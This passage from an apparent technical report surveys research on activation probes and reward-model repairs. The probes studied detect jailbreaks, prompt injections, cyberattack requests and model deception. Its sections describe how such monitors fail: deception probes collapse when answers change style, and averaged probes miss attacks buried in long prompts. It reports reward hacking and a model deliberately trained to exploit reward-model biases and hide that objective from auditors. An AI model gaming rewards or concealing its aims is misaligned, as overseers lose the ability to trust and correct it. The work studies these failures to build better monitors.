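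In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied it to linear probes that detect malicious prompts. The 18 datasets contained 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections (malicious instructions inside material such as emails that an AI agent processes). After two closely related datasets were merged, six datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only benign ones.

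| Model whose activations the probe reads | AUC, random split | AUC, LODO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The averages combine very different results from individual datasets. With Llama, the probe caught 91% of the prompts in AdvBench but only 43% of those in HarmBench, though both consist of harmful requests. It also caught 98.9% of the injections in InjecAgent, while the probe on the smaller Qwen model caught none. Datasets with a single label don't explain the whole gap, because it averaged 12.5 points on five datasets with mixed labels.

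Fomin doesn't attribute the entire gap to shortcuts. A held-out dataset may contain a kind of attack that the other datasets lack, and even a classifier without shortcuts could miss it. The LODO figure also pools scores from separately trained probes, whose best thresholds vary widely, so some of the drop may come from combining scores that are on different scales.

To look for shortcuts directly, Fomin trained a probe on SAE entries and compared each entry's weight in the full probe, w, with its weight when one dataset is missing:

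retention = minimum over datasets i of w(without i) / w

An entry whose weight falls from 0.8 to 0.1 when one dataset is left out has a retention of at most 0.125. Among the 50 entries with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5 for Llama and 22 for Gemma. These counts depend on the cut-off, and low retention doesn't necessarily indicate a shortcut. An entry that detects real tool-based attacks would also lose its weight if the only dataset containing such attacks were left out. Removing the 14 Llama entries changed the pooled AUC by only 0.1 points because other entries compensated.

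A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the SAE entries with 96.6% accuracy. This shows that the activations encode the source, but not that the probe uses it. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset gives better evidence of entanglement. It lowered average LODO accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on InjecAgent. The directions that identify the source evidently overlap with those that identify attacks, so removing one damages the other. Fomin tried seven standard fixes, including adversarial training and reweighting, and the best improved average accuracy by 0.7 points.

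*False Sense of Security* (2025) gives more direct evidence that such probes rely on surface patterns. It identifies two kinds, the structure of the instructions and trigger words associated with harmful content. With ordinary instructions from the Dolly dataset as the benign class, one probe was 99% to 100% accurate on four malicious-prompt datasets. Its accuracy fell to between 18% and 37% once the researchers controlled for these patterns.

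### Asking the model to classify first

David and Fomin reported a partial improvement in October 2026 (*Prompted to Discriminate*). They add a short instruction after the user's message, such as a request to label the input malicious or benign, and apply the probe to the activation at the end of that instruction. They then remove the instruction, so the model's reply doesn't change.

They tested this with LODO on 13 benchmarks and three models. Each held-out dataset's malicious prompts competed against the same pool of benign prompts, which makes it possible to include datasets with no benign prompts of their own. The table gives the average change in AUC, in points, compared with no instruction:

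| Added instruction | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The meaningless labels A and B work about as well as the real ones, so the gain doesn't depend on attack vocabulary in the instruction. David and Fomin do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness, and their design couldn't show that it does, because the malicious and benign test prompts still come from different sources. A cue such as length could separate them even in a dataset that the probe has never seen.

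Averages can also hide large drops on individual datasets. Asking Llama to read carefully helped on two datasets but lowered the AUC on a third from 83 to 63, and the mean hardly changed.

### Deception probes and changes of style

To train a deception probe, researchers usually tell a model to answer some questions honestly and others falsely, then fit a linear probe to the activations. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Sachin Kumar (2026) did this with 1,000 factual questions and four Gemma 3 models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. On held-out questions, every probe had an AUC of at least 0.998.

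Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as pirate, formal or sarcastic, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive examples of each. The average AUC fell to 0.65 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.76 for the 4-billion, 0.61 for the 12-billion and 0.49 for the largest, which is no better than guessing. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully and so overwrite the surface cues that the probe had learned.

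The remedy was to add examples in four of the styles to the training data and test on the other four. For the largest model, the AUC on the unseen styles rose to 0.983. But the second experiment also used a different layer of the network, and most of the recovery came from that change:

| Probe on the 27-billion-parameter model | Average AUC on the four unseen styles |
|---|---|
| Neutral training data, layer 27 | 0.485 |
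| Neutral training data, layer 34 | 0.921 |
| Neutral data plus four styles, layer 34 | 0.983 |

Kumar attributes the original failure to narrow training data. The table suggests that varied examples are needed for choosing the layer as well as for fitting the probe, because layer 27's failure could not be predicted from results on neutral text, where it looked perfect. Sarcasm remained the hardest unseen style, at 0.932.

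### The instruction or the deception

Kumar's labels record what the system prompt told the model to do, but the model didn't always comply. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, it gave the correct answer anyway. A probe for false answers should have trouble distinguishing these examples from honest ones. On the largest model, the probe's AUC was 0.998 for deceptive examples with correct answers and 1.000 for those with false answers.

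The probe therefore seems to detect the deceptive instruction, whose content can reach the last token through attention. The result would also fit a probe that detects an intention to deceive, which the model might form and then fail to carry out. Either kind of probe could help flag a model working under deceptive instructions, but might not work on a model that deceives without them. Kumar tested the largest model's probe on examples from MASK, a benchmark in which the model's answer contradicts its separately measured belief. The AUC was 0.147, meaning the probe usually ranked the honest answer as the more deceptive one.

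Better training data can remove the instruction as a cue. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes that differ mainly in their training data. In one training set, the system prompt supplies information that the response either repeats or contradicts, so the system prompt alone does not predict the label. A probe trained on this set may still detect any contradiction, including one that isn't intended to mislead.

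A useful deception probe should not flag honest text just because it contains false statements. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, tested published deception probes on sarcasm, a "wrong answers only" game, characters such as a medieval peasant, and requests to recite or translate a deceptive line. The probes often had high false-alarm rates, which suggests that they respond to falsehood or its framing more than to an intention to deceive.

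### Production probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has put probes into production to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained most of their probes only on short prompts and tested them on prompts that were often hundreds of thousands of tokens long. The table shows how often each classifier made a mistake:

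| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 11.4% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.1% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| Attention probe with sliding windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
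| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 14.1% |

The linear probe can fail on long prompts without having learned a shortcut, because it averages a score over all tokens. If each attack token scores +10 and every other token scores −1, a 400-token prompt containing a 200-token attack averages 4.5, while a 900,000-token prompt containing the same attack averages almost −1. A probe that scores short windows and keeps the highest result avoids most of this dilution. Training on long prompts worked as well but cost 22 times as much.

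Kramár and colleagues chose their data so that relying on its source would hurt the results. The ordinary training traffic came from one Google product, and the validation and test traffic came from another. The validation traffic contained no coding requests, while the test traffic contained only coding requests. For the long prompts, they surrounded both harmful and harmless requests with code, so the presence of code didn't indicate which requests were harmful.

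Even the sliding-window probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests had trouble with harmless look-alikes of attacks. It flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.7% of harmless security questions and 11.5% of harmless conversations written to resemble multi-turn attacks. The published rates for these conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so 11.5% probably represents seven conversations out of 61, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. When choosing a threshold, Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic 10 times as heavily as a missed attack and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a look-alike.

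### Training with a handful of positives

For some kinds of misbehaviour, a developer may have only a few confirmed examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes with 1 to 10 positive examples. Using all the available negatives (1,750 for spam emails and 340 for honesty on MASK) gave a higher AUC than using equal numbers of positives and negatives. For the five best probes, the average gain was 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. The gain almost disappeared when there were 50 to 150 positives.

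Most of the gain in spam detection also disappeared on text messages, which were not in the training data. On these messages, AUC was only 0.012 higher than with balanced training, and the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate was about 3 points lower. The probes may have learned more from the extra negatives about that email collection than about spam in general.

Synthetic positives helped in small amounts. When GPT-4o mini wrote enough new spam to double the number of positives, performance improved about as much as doubling the real examples would have. At 10 or 20 times the original number, performance declined, and Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes were fitting GPT-4o mini's style. If the negatives are real and most positives are synthetic, that style is almost enough to identify the label. Having the same model rewrite some negatives would make its style less predictive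 of the label.

### Building and testing a monitor

These results support holding out whole datasets, and holding out related ones together. Fomin warns that LODO understates the problem when datasets share a methodology, because a dataset similar to the test set remains in training. The layer and threshold should be chosen on a dataset used for neither training nor testing, since a choice made on text similar to the training data can fail as badly as Kumar's layer 27 did. Results are most useful when reported for each dataset separately and at the threshold intended for deployment, where a failure like that of the "Task:" classifier is obvious.

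Before training, the developer can pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic, with the same template and similar length, and put both through the same generator and clean-up scripts. A simple classifier given only length, punctuation and formatting should then do no better than guessing. Deception data should include truthful answers given under instructions to lie, and lies that nobody requested. Unrequested lies are hard to collect. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) used a language model to identify spontaneous deception from the responses, and found relatively few outright fabrications.

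Each style should appear in both classes, with some styles reserved for testing. If only the deceptive examples are sarcastic, adding sarcasm creates a new shortcut.

Finally, measuring false alarms requires separate test sets of harmless look-alikes, such as security homework, fiction, translation and ordinary mentions of identity, because an average over easy traffic can hide them. With one prompt that Fomin tried, a Llama-based judge caught 93% of injections hidden in other material but also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset. These test sets also have to be large. A classifier that flags none of 300 look-alikes could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 look-alikes with no false alarms.

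## Checking that the shortcut is gone and has not been replaced

A repair should stop the scorer from using the shortcut, and a language model trained against the repaired scorer should write better responses. The first doesn't guarantee the second, because training may push the language model towards another feature that the scorer rewards.

### Checks on fixed texts

The weakest check is the correlation between the score and the feature. It is very easy to compute, but it can rise after a successful repair, as it did when projection removed a penalty on verbose answers. It can also miss a strong bias within pairs, as it did with ODIN and PRISM. Repeating the counterfactual test gives much better evidence about the feature itself.

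Accuracy on conflicting pairs, where the shortcut favours the worse response, shows whether the shortcut still decides comparisons. With a single shortcut, this is usually the worst-group accuracy. With five shortcuts there are 32 groups, and the lowest result will look bad partly by chance. If a scorer's true accuracy is 70% in every group and each group has 100 pairs, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 60%. The check also misses unlabelled shortcuts.

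Bias benchmarks already include conflicting pairs. On RM-Bench, a scorer that ignores style should do about equally well on the easy, normal and hard parts, so developers need all three scores. A high score on only the hard part may just mean that the scorer penalizes formatting, as happened with the crude edit that Sun and colleagues compared with SteerRM.

RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench cover other flaws, but only known ones, and a repair may have been tuned to similar examples. He and colleagues trained their explainer partly on two existing collections of reward-hacking examples to cover more reward-hacking patterns, then tested the repaired reward models on RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench. Any overlap between the collections and the benchmarks makes the gains weaker evidence about other flaws.

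Scores on fixed texts help predict the results of training. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025), Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimised a language model against each. They used the other reward models as a substitute for true quality. According to Lamparth and colleagues, accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation with the outcome of 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO, a reinforcement learning method. But reward models with similar accuracy led to substantially different outcomes.

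### Checks on optimised responses

In a best-of-N test, the developer scores the same N responses with the original and the repaired scorer, then compares the responses each ranks highest on quality, length, confidence and any other feature of interest. This tests the scorer on the responses it ranks highest, which a fixed benchmark may not contain. The developer can reuse the same responses for every version of the repair.

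However, selection can only find habits that already appear in the language model's responses. A habit that appears in one response in 10,000 will appear in only 0.6% of sets of 64 responses, so best-of-64 would almost certainly miss something like the reward for triple spaces.

Training a language model against the scorer is the strongest check, because repeated rewards can make a rare habit common. It can still miss a shortcut that the language model would find only with longer training. The results also vary between random seeds and starting models, so a single run is weak evidence.

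### How removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for a repair that reduces reliance on one feature but redirects optimisation onto a correlated one. A small example shows how this can happen even when the repair works as the developer intended.

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the language model as it was before this training. The KL coefficient β sets the strength of this penalty. If training reaches its optimum, the new policy is

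π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy's responses vary in length and confidence, and both follow a Gaussian distribution with variance 1. Their correlation is −0.5, because longer responses contain more hedging. The reward is 0.5 × length + 0.5 × confidence, and β is 1. For Gaussian features and a linear reward, each feature's average then shifts by its covariance with the reward, divided by β:

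- length: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25
- confidence: 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 1 = 0.25

Now the developer sets the weight on length to zero:

- length: 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25
- confidence: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The drift in confidence has doubled, although the weight on confidence in the reward is still 0.5, so a counterfactual test of confidence would give the same result before and after the repair. The drift grew because the repair removed the reward for length, which had limited the drift by favouring long, hedged responses. Responses now end up shorter than they were at the start because confident responses tend to be short.

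Real responses show correlations of this kind. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. Penalising length could therefore favour endorsement. When the same models had to give only a verdict, the verdict was not reliably associated with the length of their responses, so the correlation depends on how one measures sycophancy.

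### Six possible outcomes

To classify a repair, Lamparth and colleagues compare a policy optimised against the original reward model with one optimised against the repaired version. They ask whether true quality changed and whether the average of any spurious feature other than the target changed:

| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
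| Rises | Success | Improvement with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No useful effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

An improvement with a side effect is the easiest outcome to mistake for success, because quality has gone up and a developer who measures only quality and length has no reason to look further.

The right-hand column covers shifts in either direction, including improvements. If length and confidence had a correlation of +0.5 in the example, removing the weight on length would lower the drift in confidence from 0.75 to 0.5, but the repair would still belong in the right-hand column. A developer should therefore report the direction of each shift as well as the label.

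### What scores on fixed texts cannot distinguish

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution can reliably distinguish between success, improvement with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the score is computed with access to the true quality of every text.

The proof needs only a slight extension of the example. Add a third feature, true quality, that has a weight of 1 in the reward and is uncorrelated with confidence. The developer again removes the weight on length, and β is still 1. Four starting policies differ only in how length correlates with the other two features:

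| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.20 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.25 | +0.20 | Improvement with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.4 | +0.25 | −0.20 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.4 | 0 | −0.20 | Overcorrection |

The audit texts, the original and repaired rewards, and the true quality of every audit text are the same in all four rows. Any benchmark score computed from them must also be the same, but the outcomes differ. (The published proof uses other weights and correlations.)

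The theorem shows that such cases exist, not that they are common, and it assumes that training reaches the optimum. It also depends on the audit texts coming from somewhere other than the starting policy. If they come from the starting policy and β is known, a developer can estimate the result of training, without running it, by weighting each response by exp(r/β).

In practice, those weights are often unusable. With β at 0.02, a response that scores one point higher than another gets e⁵⁰ times the other's weight, so a single response determines the whole estimate. The same samples can be used more roughly, to measure how the target feature correlates with other features among responses to the same prompt. Optimisation might move next to the features that correlate strongly with it.

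Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the scores. Halving every score leaves all rankings intact, but in the formula for the optimal policy it has the same effect as doubling β. The policy then stays closer to its starting point and exploits every shortcut less, so a repair that only shrinks the scores could look successful. Developers can detect this by comparing the standard deviation of the scores before and after the repair, and correct for it by rescaling the repaired scores to the original standard deviation.

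The choice of audit texts can also change the repair. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a reward that depends on both length and its square, so the slope of the best straight line through the scores depends on which lengths the texts cover. The estimated weight on length was −1.4 with one set of texts and +1.0 with another. Correcting for the negative weight added a reward for length, and true quality rose. Correcting for the positive weight removed a reward for length, and true quality fell.

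A developer can identify the outcome by measuring true quality and every listed spurious feature under both optimised policies, because the outcomes are defined by those measurements. The measurements are hard to obtain, since they require a trustworthy measure of quality and a complete list of spurious features. With an incomplete list, the developer can only show that none of the listed features replaced the shortcut. The classification also uses averages, so it would miss a policy whose confidence rose on medical questions and fell by the same amount on history questions.

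### A length penalty in reinforcement learning

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether another shortcut replaces a removed one by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They subtracted λ points from each score for every 100 tokens in the response, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They ran each setting four times with different random seeds, for 600 steps per run.

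They then tested the models on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, asking for an answer and the probability that it was correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers. MMLU served as a check on general ability:

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
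| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of confidence as a predictor of correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

With the penalty at λ = 8, accuracy fell and confidence rose, and both changes were statistically significant. At λ = 4 the evidence is borderline. Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence about where they started, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. Sycophancy, measured by how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back, did not change significantly.

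Lamparth and colleagues classify the result at λ = 8 as harmful substitution, and it fits their definition. It is less certain that pressure moved from length to confidence. Accuracy fell by 15 points while confidence rose by only 4, so the gap between them grew mostly because the model gave more wrong answers. The penalty could have damaged the model's factual answers in some other way, and the small rise in confidence could be a by-product.

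They did not measure whether the reward depended more on confidence after training. They also chose the penalties without estimating how strongly the reward model favoured length, so λ = 8 may go well beyond removing the bias. Repeating the run with an added penalty on confident wording would help show whether confidence was the cause, because accuracy should recover if it was.

The experiment was also small. On a single GPU, its settings give one prompt and four responses per step, or about 2,400 responses per run. The 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 is 29% to 52%. The results cover one language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, with responses capped at 256 tokens during training. They show that a length penalty can reduce accuracy while MMLU and response length look fine, but not how often this happens or whether larger models are equally vulnerable.

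In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), Miao, Zhang and colleagues applied the same kind of penalty to three other models, of 7 to 8 billion parameters. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the win rate still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was overly cautious refusals. That study did not compare the refusals with those of an unpenalised model, so it doesn't establish that the penalty caused them.

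### Published length corrections under best-of-N

The best-of-N tests cover more reward models. Lamparth and colleagues tested the correction from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), the method compared earlier with null-space projection. It subtracts a smooth curve that predicts the score from length. The table shows correlations among responses to the same AlpacaEval prompt, and how often the corrected model's selections beat the original's in length-adjusted comparisons:

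| Reward model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% |

All four newer models favoured shorter responses after the correction. On GSM8K maths problems, the correction instead made them favour longer ones, raising their correlations with length from within 0.03 of zero to between 0.07 and 0.15. For the Allen Institute's model, the accuracy of the selected answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. A single curve fitted across all prompts can't separate the effect of length from differences between prompts, so it can overcorrect on some tasks and introduce a bias on others.

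Even the correlation within prompts doesn't predict the win rate well. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the most negative correlation after the correction and also the highest win rate. Length is only one influence on which response wins, so a best-of-N test should measure the quality of the selected responses directly.

The null-space projection from *One Bias After Another* did better on most of these measures, but some of the researchers who ran the comparison also developed it. The comparison used the calibration method's default strength for every reward model, and tuning it might have improved that method's results.

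Neither test tracked confidence or sycophancy in the selected responses. Where quality fell, the cause could be overcorrection or substitution.

### The survey of published repairs

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on reducing bias in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to establish clean success. Five of the methods lowered true quality in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of them comes from the best-of-N tests above. Twelve others improved the optimised policy, but their papers do not report the effect on a stated list of other features. The remaining 13 do not measure how the repair changes an optimised policy's quality.

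Many of the repairs may have worked, but none of the papers measured confidence under an optimised policy. This is a serious gap for length corrections because several reward models penalise hedging, and shortening a response often removes it.

Cost explains part of the gap. Comparing an original and a repaired reward model on two starting models, with four seeds each, takes 16 training runs. This is affordable for a 3-billion-parameter model, since Lamparth and colleagues ran each of their experiments on a single rented GPU or through an API, but it may not be for a very large model. A reasonable compromise is to compare candidate repairs using best-of-N, train small models against the best one or two, and track the same features during the large run the developer had already planned. The small runs can reveal a problem but can't rule out one that appears only in the larger model.

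### When the language model knows about the shortcut

Optimisation can find a shortcut by trial and error, but a language model that knows about the shortcut might exploit it without that process. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit reward model biases and conceal that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated this with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

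The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for film recommendations or for unnecessary decimal places. They then used DPO to favour responses that exploited more of these biases. A classifier that counted the biases took the place of a real reward model. They left five biases out of this second stage, but the model began to exploit those five more often too, having only read about them.

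Further training taught the model to hide its objective. Automated questioning had often led it to mention the reward model biases, but after this training it almost never did, even when the questioner knew what to look for.

Researchers built this behaviour on purpose, so the result is not evidence that ordinary training produces it. But a language model that would never find a rare shortcut, such as triple spaces, by chance could start using it after reading about it. A developer who leaves a shortcut in place because it seems too obscure to matter is therefore relying partly on the model not knowing about it. Asking the model whether it exploits the shortcut may not help, so the test has to measure the feature in its responses.

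### A test protocol

1. **Before the repair, decide what to measure.** List the spurious features to track, including length, confidence, sycophancy, formatting and anything an automated search has found. Choose a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the reward model, such as questions with known answers or human ratings. Set the largest acceptable change for each measure.
2. **Test the repaired scorer on fixed texts.** Repeat the counterfactual test for every listed feature on each kind of prompt. Report accuracy on both agreeing and conflicting pairs, correlations within prompts, and the standard deviation of the scores. For an oversight classifier, hold out whole datasets.
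3. **Run best-of-N.** Let the original and the repaired scorer choose from the same responses, using at least two starting models from different families. Compare the choices on quality and on every listed feature.
4. **Train a policy against each scorer.** Use the same starting model, prompts and KL coefficient, with scores rescaled to the same standard deviation and at least four seeds. Measure everything again, and report each change with its direction and uncertainty.
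5. **If quality falls, apply only part of the repair.** Try a quarter, half and three-quarters of the full correction. If one of these beats the original scorer, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the repair is probably removing useful information.
6. **Search the new policy's responses for features that aren't on the list.** Have people read a sample, and run the automated search on responses from the trained model. Add anything new to the list and test it with counterfactual pairs before making the next repair.
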